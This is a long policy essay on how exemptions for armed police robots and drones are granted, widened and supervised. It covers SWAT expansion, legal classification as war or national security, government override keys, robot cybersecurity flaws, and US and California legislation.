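In *Militarizing American Police* (1997), the criminologists Peter Kraska and Victor Kappeler surveyed police departments in places with at least 50,000 people, and 548 replied. By 1995 about nine in ten had a SWAT team or something similar, up from roughly six in ten in the early 1980s. About three quarters of the teams' work that year was serving warrants that police considered risky, mostly in drug raids, and less than 4% was responding to hostage situations. Kraska later estimated that American police sent out SWAT teams about 3,000 times a year in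 the early 1980s and about 45,000 times a year by the mid-2000s.

The ACLU's *War Comes Home* (2014) examined more than 800 deployments by 20 police agencies, mostly in 2011 and 2012. Officers were searching someone's home in 79% of them, and only 7% involved a hostage, a barricaded person or an active shooter. These figures are close to Kraska's, although the sample may not represent the whole country because the ACLU chose which agencies to ask and depended on the records they handed over.

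SWAT teams came to be used for more purposes and by more police departments, and no legislature had to vote for the change. A department could decide for itself that a search was dangerous enough to need the team. Departments also had financial reasons to use their teams for drug searches. A trained team costs money even when there are no hostages to rescue, while drug searches are common, and departments could receive federal grants for drug enforcement and keep part of what they seized.

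#### Whether the wider use made anyone safer

Police can defend this widening by saying that drug dealers are often armed and a well-trained team is the safest way to search their homes. The political scientist Jonathan Mummolo tested part of this claim in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime but may harm police reputation* (2018). He used records from about 9,000 American police agencies to compare how crime and violence against officers changed after an agency acquired a SWAT team with how they changed over the same period in agencies that had not gained or lost one. If SWAT teams protected officers or deterred criminals, the agencies that acquired one should have had less violence against officers or less crime relative to the others.

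Mummolo found no detectable benefit from SWAT teams for officers' safety or local crime rates. His method removes differences between agencies that stay the same over time, such as a city's size. It can't fully rule out that some agencies set up a team because they expected trouble, which would hide a benefit. The study also doesn't show that SWAT teams are bad at rescuing hostages, because rescues are too rare to affect an agency's yearly figures much, so it is better evidence against using SWAT teams routinely than against having them.

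Mummolo also studied Maryland, which required police to report every SWAT deployment from 2010 to 2014. The state passed the law after officers raided the home of an innocent small-town mayor and shot his two dogs. About nine in ten of the roughly 8,200 deployments were for search warrants. Police sent the teams more often to areas with more Black residents, even after Mummolo took local crime rates into account.

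The Maryland law did not reduce the number of SWAT raids. Police reported around 1,600 deployments in each of the five years before the law expired. Supporters of conditional exceptions for armed robots often rely on public reports to keep police within limits. In Maryland, the reports showed how police used their SWAT teams but gave nobody the power to refuse a deployment.

### Less-lethal drones in North Dakota and in schools

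North Dakota's 2015 drone law restricted the police, because no state law had stopped them from arming drones before. News reports often described it instead as the first law in the United States to allow armed police drones. Rick Becker, the state representative who introduced the bill, wanted to ban all weapons on police drones. After a police association lobbied for a change, legislators banned only lethal weapons. This left police free to fit drones with tear gas, pepper spray, rubber bullets or stun guns.

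Opponents of armed robots fear that milder weapons will lead to stronger ones. That has not happened in North Dakota, where no police force is known to have used even the milder weapons from a drone. Police had an obvious opportunity in 2016, during months of protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, but they used tear gas, rubber bullets and water hoses on the protesters from the ground.

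This is good evidence that police do not always use a power just because they have it. However, small drones in 2016 could carry little and fly only briefly, so officers may have found the older equipment better. Since 2018, a federal law has also barred people from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator permits it. That law may have discouraged deadly weapons more than North Dakota's did.

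The irritant-spraying drones planned for schools in Georgia and Florida are a newer test of whether exceptions stay narrow. Stopping an active shooter is about as narrow a purpose as an armed robot could have, and the weapon is mild, but a private company's remote pilots would fly the drones. If legislators had thought of armed drones as police equipment, the plan already widens the group of users.

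The trials were due to start only in the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to say whether their purpose will stay narrow. The EFF argues that the trials help make armed drones look like a normal solution to other policing problems. Researchers could check this prediction by watching whether a school starts sending drones to fights or trespassers, a nearby police force buys the same model, or the company replaces the irritant with a stun gun.

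The EFF also expects equipment to spread from the armed forces to the police, as happened with surveillance balloons first used by the military. If so, exempting only the armed forces could still lead to police using armed drones, because manufacturers would develop the drones for the military and then look for other customers.

### Ten years after Dallas

The best evidence against the prediction that exceptions will widen is that no other American police force is known to have killed anyone with a robot in the ten years since the remote-controlled killing in Dallas. The two explosive breaches in Maine slightly widened the purposes for which police had used robots carrying explosives, but nothing like the growth of SWAT raids followed. San Francisco withdrew its permission for police to use robots for deadly force.

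Few places in the United States had a rule against police using a robot to kill a gunman, as Dallas police did, yet such killings have remained rare. This suggests that a lack of rules doesn't always lead to wider use. Police may have held back because they rarely faced a gunman they could reach with a robot but not with a rifle. They may also have feared lawsuits or a public backlash.

| Case | Who directed the force or made the decision | What widened | Who could widen it |
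|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in Hungary | Software suggested matches and an officer chose | Purposes | Parliament, in one day |
| SWAT teams | Officers at the scene | Purposes and users | Each police department |
| Less-lethal drones in North Dakota | No known use | Nothing so far | Each department for less-lethal weapons; the legislature for deadly ones |
| Drones in Georgia and Florida schools | Remote pilots | Users; too early to judge the rest | Schools and the company, within state law |
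| Deadly force by police robots in the United States | Remote operators | Purposes, slightly | Usually each department; in San Francisco, elected supervisors |

### Which features went with narrow use

With so few cases, any pattern could be a coincidence, but the most noticeable difference between them is how easily police could fit the new power into everyday work. Police serve warrants constantly, so there is always work for a SWAT team. Once a country has a face recognition system, using it for another offence takes almost no extra work. A bomb-disposal robot, by contrast, is slow to prepare, and few incidents last long enough or are serious enough to justify using one.

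How officials made the decision also seems to have mattered. San Francisco required two public votes, which left time for the backlash. Hungary's parliament finished within a day, and American police departments could expand their use of SWAT teams without any vote. A compulsory delay gives people time to object, though it does not guarantee a narrow exception.

A written list of permitted purposes did not reliably keep an exception narrow. Hungary ignored the AI Act's list, while North Dakota allowed its police to use less-lethal drones without listing permitted purposes, and they apparently never used them. A list can still help if a court or regulator is willing to stop police who go beyond it. Otherwise, it mainly lets critics prove that police have violated it.

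These patterns suggest that Dallas is a poor guide to how police will use drones. Many departments already send unarmed drones to everyday emergency calls, and a drone that always carried pepper spray would have it available at every call. It would resemble a SWAT team more than a bomb-disposal robot. A legislature that wanted to allow armed drones only in rare emergencies could require police to keep them separate from the drones they fly every day and to get approval from someone outside the department before using them for a new purpose.

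## Who decides that a use counts as policing, war or national security

A government can sometimes escape a limit on police robots without widening an exception, by calling an operation national security or war rather than policing. Different rules then apply, or none. The government usually chooses the label first, and a court may review that choice later if someone is able to bring a case.

In a hypothetical case, a man who plans to bomb a railway station next month is asleep in a farmhouse in an EU country. An armed drone hovers above the roof, and its AI software can select and attack a target without an operator.

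| If the operation is | May the state kill him now? | Does the EU's AI Act apply to the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | No, because he is not an imminent threat and officers could arrest him | Yes |
| National security in peacetime | No, for the same reason | No, if the system serves only that purpose |
| Part of an armed conflict | Yes, if he is an enemy fighter and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive | No, if the system serves only military purposes |

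Classifying a use as national security removes rules about AI and often lets a government keep its records secret. It gives officers no new right to kill, and they still have to justify force under the ordinary law. Classifying a use as war, however, changes the rules on when killing is lawful.

Classifying a use as war can also make the rules stricter. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it, so a robot that fires tear gas could be legal for police but not for an army in battle.

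A government can classify a killing as part of a war after it has happened. On 2 September 2025, American forces killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean that President Trump said was carrying drugs. The US Coast Guard would normally have stopped such a boat and arrested the crew. About a month later, after further attacks, the administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. People ordered these attacks, but a government could make the same argument about an attack by an autonomous drone.

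Other governments avoid the word "war", perhaps because it suggests that they have lost control. Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency in Chechnya when its aircraft bombed the village of Katyr-Yurt in 2000. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights therefore judged the bombing by peacetime standards and found that Russia had violated the right to life.

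### The European dispute over national security

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. France and Belgium had made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations. Several governments argued that EU privacy law could not apply, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The court ruled that EU law still applies when a state places duties on private companies in a field the EU regulates.

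The label still mattered, because the court let governments order such record-keeping for a limited time to meet a serious threat to national security. Later rulings confirmed that the threat must be "genuine and present or foreseeable" and rest on concrete circumstances, according to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026). In 2022, in a case brought by a convicted Irish murderer, the judges ruled that even very serious crime does not count as such a threat.

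The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the AI Act departs from this case law. She reads the 2020 ruling as placing only purely governmental activity outside EU law, whereas the Act also excludes companies' work on systems meant exclusively for national security. She adds that the court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which overrides the Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exclusion. Governments had already sought an almost identical clause in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy in 2021.

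The governments base their answer on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. On this view, the exclusion takes nothing away from EU law, because the EU never had the power to regulate national security.

The court has already rejected the broadest form of that argument, but a more modest version is harder to dismiss. The EU does not have to regulate everything it could. The 2020 ruling was about how far an existing privacy law reached, and legislators can normally give a new law a narrower scope. The exclusion is therefore probably valid, although the court reads security exceptions strictly.

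The case law may also restrain robots less than it protects telephone records. If an intelligence agency buys an armed robot for its own staff to use, the state has not forced a company to do anything, and a court might well treat this as purely governmental activity. But Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data protection law can still apply when a security agency uses personal data that a company or the police originally collected. A robot that searched a crowd for faces on a police watchlist might therefore remain subject to that law, whatever the agency called its mission.

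#### Telling national security from public security

Vogiatzoglou thinks even an honest government would struggle to distinguish national security from public security. The court defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. EU law defines public security in much the same words, as protection from a serious threat to one of society's fundamental interests. The court separates the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat and by whether it is specific or part of the general risk of disorder and crime.

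A judge can apply that test after an operation, but a manufacturer needs to know which rules apply before it sells the robot. A company that supplies both police and intelligence agencies could build two versions, only one of which complies with the AI Act, or a single compliant version. Vogiatzoglou doubts that it would pay to build systems for national security alone to avoid the Act. This is plausible for software that many agencies buy, but less so for weapons, which companies often build for a single customer.

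Governments have stretched the "national security" label elsewhere. Prabu and Wisniak describe how Spain cited national security in 2018 when it refused to release the source code of a program that decided who got help with electricity bills. Spain's Supreme Court ordered its release in 2025. Serbia gave the same reason for refusing to show its equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services. Both cases were about secrecy rather than force, but the Spanish case shows that correcting a label through the courts can take seven years.

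In the EU, reclassifying a police operation as war or national security would matter little for an armed robot as such. It would matter much more for a robot dog with face recognition, because the ban on live biometric identification and the other duties would no longer apply.

#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention, for signature in 2024. Under Article 3(2), countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. A separate paragraph excludes national defence altogether.

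Vogiatzoglou finds the AI treaty's national security exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. The exemption does limited damage, though, because the Convention still applies. If a security agency's robot killed someone unlawfully, the family could still bring a case under the right to life. But the agency might not have had to take the precautions the AI treaty would otherwise require, such as assessing the system's risks beforehand.

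### The UN talks cover war

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty applies to armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". Unless governments agreed on a wider scope, a new protocol to the treaty would not cover police who sent an autonomous robot against a crowd. The protocol would also not cover remote-controlled weapons, because the talks concern only machines that select and attack targets themselves.

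A group of government experts spent three years on a draft. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention police, law enforcement or human rights law by name. Its description of an autonomous weapon is still broad enough to cover many police machines, because it includes weapons that people can use merely to injure. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to a United Nations transcript. A robot that chose whom to hit with rubber bullets could therefore count as an autonomous weapon, but the draft would not regulate its use by police.

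The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the text requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The December draft had referred more broadly to international law, "in particular" the law of war. The change makes the text even less useful to someone facing a police robot in peacetime. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support.

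#### What the November conference decided

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

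Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including Israel, Russia and the United States (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia says existing law is enough and states should choose their own methods of human control.

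#### Who wants police use covered

The clearest calls for rules on policing have come from organisations, and support for a treaty does not imply support for such rules. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the campaign group Article 36 objected that the draft gave the law of war priority over human rights law, and asked governments to discuss human rights law in more depth. Varella (2026), writing for a women's peace organisation in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, pointed to people already suffering from AI in border control and policing. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, by design or in practice.

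The ICRC has proposed wording that could apply to the police indirectly. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that autonomous weapons designed to attack people might end up in law enforcement, where they would probably be incompatible with human rights law. The ICRC asked governments to prohibit, "in all circumstances", the development and use of autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact".

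That phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which binds police as well as armies because it forbids such mines under any circumstances. Governments negotiated that treaty outside the 1980 convention after talks there had produced only partial limits. They could also negotiate a separate treaty on autonomous weapons and include policing from the start. Russia opposes moving the talks out of the convention, and a separate treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Even if the talks stay inside the convention, a ban on developing these weapons would leave police with fewer to buy.

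### How to classify the strikes in Haiti

Haiti's remote-controlled drone strikes look like policing in some ways and war in others. Police officers help carry them out against gang members, whom the government regards as criminals. But the gangs control most of the capital, and in April 2025 the government adopted what it called a war budget.

Human Rights Watch applies the rules on policing, and so called some of the strikes apparent extrajudicial killings. Jurist's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* notes that such killings violate customary international law and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN human rights office has also examined the strikes as a human rights matter, but human rights law applies in both peace and war, so this does not rule out an armed conflict. The government's position is harder to establish because it has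 given the international community no information about the Task Force's mandate.

Fighting inside a single country is legally an armed conflict if the violence is more intense than riots and ordinary crime, and if the armed group is organised enough to sustain military operations. Calling the spending plan a war budget does not change whether the fighting meets these conditions. Haiti probably meets the first, given the thousands of deaths each year and the territory the gangs hold. The second is less certain. The main gangs have formed a coalition, Viv Ansanm, but it is unclear how far its leaders can command the members. The United States designated the coalition a terrorist organisation in May 2025, which allows sanctions and prosecutions but does not affect either condition.

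The legality of the September 2025 strike on a gang leader's birthday celebration depends partly on whether it counts as policing or war. Under the rules on policing, the Task Force could lawfully have killed him only if that was strictly unavoidable to protect life, and someone attending a party rarely poses an immediate threat to life. Under the law of war, he might have been a lawful target even at a party, if his role was to fight or to command fighters. The pilots' commanders would still have had to call off the attack if they expected excessive harm to civilians, and the dead included several children. Gang members who only collected extortion money would not have been lawful targets under either set of rules.

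A finding of armed conflict would excuse some but not all of the strikes. It would also expose both sides to prosecution for war crimes, which may be one reason for a government to leave unclear whether an armed conflict exists.

The UN Security Council was more explicit about the international Gang Suppression Force, which it authorised to support Haitian forces "in strict compliance with international law, including international human rights law". Human Rights Watch has asked this force to withhold operational support from the Haitians until they have safeguards against unlawful killings. The international force and the Task Force are fighting the same gangs. If the international force used its reconnaissance drones to find where a gang leader was sleeping and told the Task Force, and a Task Force pilot then killed him in bed, the international force would struggle to argue that it had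 kept to its mandate.

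## Whether a robot with a government override can be kept secure

If the law lets the police, but not private owners, use robots to hurt people, a manufacturer that builds in a limit on harm has to decide how the police will bypass it. One option is a government override, which lets an authorised agency switch the limit off. No company appears to sell a robot with such an override today, so the best evidence on whether one would be secure comes from a long dispute about encrypted messages and from research on the security of existing robots.

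### Three ways to build the exemption

A manufacturer could make a separate model without a harm limit for the state, make a single model with an override, or build no limit into the robot and rely on a contract in which buyers promise not to arm it.

| | Separate state model | One model with an override | Limit only in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can lift the limit | The manufacturer, by choosing whom to sell the state model to | Whoever holds the key: the agency, the manufacturer or both | The company can change the terms, but anyone with the robot can ignore them |
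| Someone steals the robot | The thief has a robot with no limit | The limit stays on unless the thief also gets the key | The thief has a robot with no limit and has promised nothing |
| The agency resells it | The buyer gets a robot with no limit | The agency can delete the key first | The next owner may not be bound by the contract |
| An insider misuses it | Anyone who can get to the robot can use it to hurt people | The insider also needs the key, and the robot can record who used it | Anyone who can get to the robot can arm it, and the company may never find out |

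An override does best in this table because a thief needs both a robot and the key. But it is also the only design that builds a way to remove the limit into otherwise safe robots. If every robot of that model accepts the same key, a thief who has it could unlock robots owned by factories and families.

A separate state model avoids this only if it differs from the civilian model in more than its software. Otherwise, someone who obtained a copy of the state software might install it on a civilian robot. The manufacturer could make this harder by having each robot accept only software approved for its serial number.

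A contract ban like the one Boston Dynamics places on Spot won't stop a thief, though it may stop a police department. Software limits can't prevent every misuse either, because someone could tape a gun to a robot's back and fire it with a separate trigger, and the robot might detect only the extra weight. An override therefore matters most for what the robot does with its own body, such as running into people or pinning them down, and for weapons connected to its controls.

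### How the risk grows with the number of agencies

Suppose that each of *n* agencies holds an override, and that each has a chance *p* of losing it in a given year, whether to a hacker, a thief or a dishonest employee. If the losses are independent, the chance that every agency keeps its override is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one loss is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each agency's yearly chance of a loss, *p*, is 1 in 10,000. With 100 agencies, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 1%. With 18,000, roughly the number of police agencies in the United States, it is about 83%. Reducing that to 1% would require a *p* of about 1 in 1.8 million.

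These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and most small police departments would never own an armed robot. But the example shows why a legislature should care how many agencies get an override as well as how careful each one is.

Losses may also be correlated. If all 18,000 agencies kept their overrides on one company's server, a single break-in could expose every one of them. If either all the overrides are lost or none are, the yearly chance of any loss falls to 1 in 10,000, but a loss would be catastrophic. The average is still 1.8 lost overrides a year, the same as if losses were independent. Something similar happened with home robots in early 2026, when one flaw reportedly gave an outsider access to as many as 7,000 of them, including live camera feeds, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered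 List* (2026).

Revoking a stolen override limits how long a thief can use it, though it doesn't make losses less likely. With 1.8 losses a year, stolen overrides would work for a total of about 160 days a year if agencies took 90 days to notice and cancel each one, and for about two days if they took one day. However, a thief could keep a stolen robot offline so that it never received the cancellation. A manufacturer could instead make each override expire after a few hours unless the agency renewed it, but the robot might then lock itself during a stand-off in a basement with no signal.

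### What the dispute over encrypted messages suggests

Police have wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages since at least the 1990s. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government could obtain the keys. It later abandoned the plan. When American and British leaders revived the general idea, 15 computer scientists and security experts argued against it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, gave three main reasons:

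- Secure messaging systems increasingly delete each key after use, so that a thief cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping keys that could unlock them.
- Guaranteed access would make systems more complex, and complex systems have more flaws.
- The stored keys would attract attackers, and anyone who stole them would have the same access as the police.

Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that police want access quickly. This makes it impractical to keep the keys offline or divide them among several people, as security engineers would normally do with something so valuable.

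Some evidence about the security of government overrides comes from telephone networks, which have had to allow wiretaps. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the wiretap function of a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen to about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. The US National Security Agency later tested telephone switches built to allow lawful wiretaps and found security problems in every one submitted.

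A much larger breach came to light in 2024. Hackers whom US officials linked to China had broken into several American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information subject to law enforcement requests. Critics had warned that foreign governments could exploit systems built for the police in much this way.

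Supporters of police access reply that a system designed carefully from the start would be safer than one patched later. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules rather than a secret back door. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a more specific design. Police would need a warrant and physical possession of the suspect's phone. The manufacturer would release a code for that phone alone, and the phone would then permanently disable itself for normal use. Ozzie argued that companies already protect the keys they use to approve software updates, which would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. Critics, some of whom had helped write the 2015 paper, replied that a company uses those keys rarely but would have to answer police requests all the time.

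#### Where the comparison fails

The comparison with encryption is weaker than it looks, because police need to unlock only the robots they own. Police can't know in advance which phones will belong to suspects, so guaranteed access to suspects' phones has to be built into every phone. A robot manufacturer can leave the override out of its civilian robots and give each police robot a key that works on no other machine. Abelson and colleagues asked how a company could tie an unlocking request to one phone and be sure that the agency held it lawfully. For a police robot, the manufacturer could answer most of that question from its sales records.

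If one key opened every robot, the 83% in the example would be the yearly chance of a national disaster. If each agency's key opens a single robot, it is the yearly chance that some department loses control of one machine. That would still be serious, but it is closer to the risk police already accept when officers carry guns that someone might steal.

Robots also allow a simple safeguard that encrypted messaging does not. The manufacturer could require an officer to turn a physical key that connects the weapon's firing circuit before the robot leaves the van. A hacker in another country could not turn that key. The key would protect less against an insider, but a department could require two officers with different keys.

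However, a stolen robot override is more dangerous than a stolen message key. The thief can use an armed robot to kill people, rather than only read private conversations, and cancelling the override afterwards does not help the victims. As with message keys, if a company builds an override for American police, China may ask for one too, and the company will find it hard to explain why only some governments should have it.

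### How secure police robots are now

An attacker who can take full control of a robot's main computer may not need the override, because they can change or delete the software that stops the robot harming people. The danger an override adds therefore depends on how secure the robot is without it.

In September 2025, two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw that let a nearby attacker take complete control of several robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. An infected robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over too, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). An attacker could therefore take over a whole fleet by compromising one robot.

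Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that all of Unitree's G1 humanoids shared the same built-in keys, and that the robot sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They nonetheless called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Another researcher published two further G1 flaws in August 2026, and The Hacker News could not confirm which software versions fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

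At least one police force seems to have tried Unitree's robots for dangerous work. In August 2025, firearms officers in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a remote-controlled robot dog with thermal cameras (Jacques, 2025, *Nottinghamshire Police firearms officers trial ‘revolutionary’ robot dog*). BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* identifies the maker as Unitree and says the force was considering it for armed sieges.

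American police more often buy Spot, and their use of it is growing, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). Seattle's bomb squad recently paid $360,000 for one and plans to get a second (TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026)). Each Spot has its own cryptographic keys, according to Sabouri's survey of robot dogs, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). A key stolen from one Spot should therefore not open the rest, and a government override would need the same protection.

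Sabouri also lists publicly disclosed flaws in robots made by Ghost Robotics, which sells to armed forces. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s weekly round-up for 4 December 2026, reported a flaw that let strangers hijack a "military-style robot dog".

This evidence is limited. Of about 130 sources in Sabouri's survey, only 15 were peer-reviewed studies with tests on robot dogs. The survey relied on public information, so Spot could have flaws that nobody has published. Researchers found the Unitree flaws, which doesn't show that criminals have used them against the police. But an attacker would have more reason to look for flaws in a robot that carried a weapon. Even an unarmed robot can do harm, since a 50-kilogram robot dog running at three metres a second hits with about as much energy as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

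Robots run by AI models have a further weakness, because people can sometimes mislead the model about who is giving it orders.

### The American Security Robotics Act

Congress has so far concentrated on where robots come from. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the American Security Robotics Act on 26 March 2026, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the House version a week later. The bill would ban federal agencies from buying ground robots made by companies based in or controlled by China and a few other rival countries. Agencies would have to stop using the ones they already had a year after the bill became law.

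The bill covers both remote-controlled and autonomous robots, but not drones. It also bars anyone, including local police, from spending federal money on the forbidden robots. Seattle, for example, bought its Spot with a federal grant, and under the bill it generally could not use such a grant for a Unitree robot.

Four departments could get an exemption: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and State. Between them they include the armed forces, the FBI and the border agencies. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) requires that buying or using the robot be in the national interest, and that one of these conditions also be met:

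- The only purpose is research, testing or training of certain kinds, such as work on cybersecurity or on defences against robots.
- The only purpose is counter-terrorism, counterintelligence, a protective mission, or a federal criminal or national security investigation.
- The robot can no longer exchange data with the foreign company, and the head of the department has decided that it poses no cybersecurity risk to national security.

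The exemption for research makes sense, because the armed forces can't learn to defend themselves against Chinese robots without taking some apart. The exemption for counter-terrorism is harder to defend. An agency that qualified under it would not have to cut the robot's connection to its maker or check its security, so the FBI could send an unmodified Chinese robot into a siege, where a hijacked robot could do a great deal of harm. The bill could fix this by requiring the security check for every use outside a laboratory, and it could also require someone outside the department to do the check. The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Cotton and Schumer, contains the same exemptions.

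The House bill's latest recorded action was its referral to a committee, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. In July the House passed a narrower ban, in a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The ban would not cover robot dogs.

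The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it stopped approving new models of mobile robots made in any foreign country. The national security agencies behind the decision warned that "malign actors" could "remotely commandeer the robots", according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). But the rule does not affect what the federal government buys or uses, so it does not cover the armed forces or federal police. The Defense Department can also exempt particular foreign robots after reviewing their risks.

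The FCC's rule could make some security flaws harder to fix, because makers of foreign robots that already had approval may update the software but need a waiver to change the hardware. The FCC granted the first such waiver in October, according to *Covered List Roundup*, a bulletin from the law firm Wiley.

Neither the bill nor the FCC's rule sets a security standard for American robots. An American company could give all its robots the same key, as Unitree did, and still sell them to the police. A purchasing rule that required a separate key for each robot and prompt repairs would deal with that problem wherever the robot was made. For now, a city police department can use its own money to buy a Unitree model that the FCC approved before July.

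## How exemptions are supervised

Suppose a city lets its police use a remote-controlled robot to fire tear gas into a building where an armed suspect is holding out. No single check would catch every way officers could misuse that permission. They might mount a more dangerous launcher than the city intended, send the robot to a protest, gas the wrong flat, or routinely use it for ordinary arrests.

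| Check | When it works | Misuse it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before purchase | Before police own the robot | A launcher the city does not want police to have | Misuse of equipment the city approved |
| Approval before each use | Minutes or hours before | Sending the robot to a protest | Mistakes during the operation |
| Public reporting | Months after | A drift from sieges to ordinary arrests | Anything police leave out |
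| Independent inspection | Usually after, sometimes without warning | Missing or false records | Misuse that the inspector has no power to examine |
| Expiry date | On a set day, perhaps years later | A permission that police have stretched or never needed | Everything before that day |
| Lawsuit by an injured person | Usually years after | Gassing the wrong flat | Harm to people who cannot prove what happened or afford a lawyer |

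Of these, only approval can stop a particular misuse before anyone gets hurt, and how well it works depends on who gives it. San Francisco's abandoned policy let senior police officers approve each use of deadly force, whereas EU law requires police to get approval from a judge or an independent authority for live face recognition. Outside approval may take longer to get, but an outsider has less reason to grant it.

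A commander who must approve each use in advance also knows less about what they are approving when the robot is autonomous. The commander can ask the operator of a remote-controlled robot whom they intend to gas, but an autonomous robot selects the person after the approval, so the commander can approve only a place, a time and a kind of target.

Investigators may examine an incident without examining the robot's role in it. In April 2020, police in Maine used a robot to blow the door off a house, then shot and killed the man inside when he came out firing. According to *Police can now legally use killer robots* (Har and Lauer, 2022), the state attorney general's report covered only the gunfire. By December 2022, the same office had not finished reviewing the tactics police used in Dixmont four and a half years earlier. Michael Grendell sued over the explosion in Dixmont, but the case was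 settled, so no court ruled on whether police may use a robot that way. People harmed by soldiers have even less chance in court, because American law bars most claims over combat.

An expiry date helps only if it applies to the power being supervised rather than to the supervision. Maryland's law on SWAT teams expired after five years, which ended the duty to report raids but not the power to carry them out.

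### California's approval law

AB 481, a 2021 California law, led to San Francisco's votes on armed robots. It requires local police to get approval from elected officials for "military equipment". According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *AB 481* page, that includes "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", armed or not. That phrase might not cover autonomous robots, which nobody pilots. But the law lists tear gas and projectile launchers separately, and elected officials can add other equipment.

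The process has four main steps:

1. The police department publishes a draft policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The policy describes the equipment, its cost, its permitted uses, the training officers need and how people can complain.
2. The city council votes in public, or the county board does if the equipment is for a sheriff. It may approve the equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and if the policy will protect people's rights.
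3. Each year the department reports how it used the equipment, what it cost, and any complaints or violations. It also holds a public meeting.
4. The elected body votes each year on whether to renew its approval. If police broke the rules for a type of equipment, it must withdraw permission or require changes.

San Diego's council approved a robotic tactical vehicle, the TAC-CAT, in the summer of 2026. Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the San Diego Special Weapons and Tactics Association donated the vehicle. AB 481 covers donations, so the council had a say over the gift, which it might not have had if it controlled only the police budget. Police would also have to return to the council before using the vehicle in a way it had not approved, such as to deliver tear gas.

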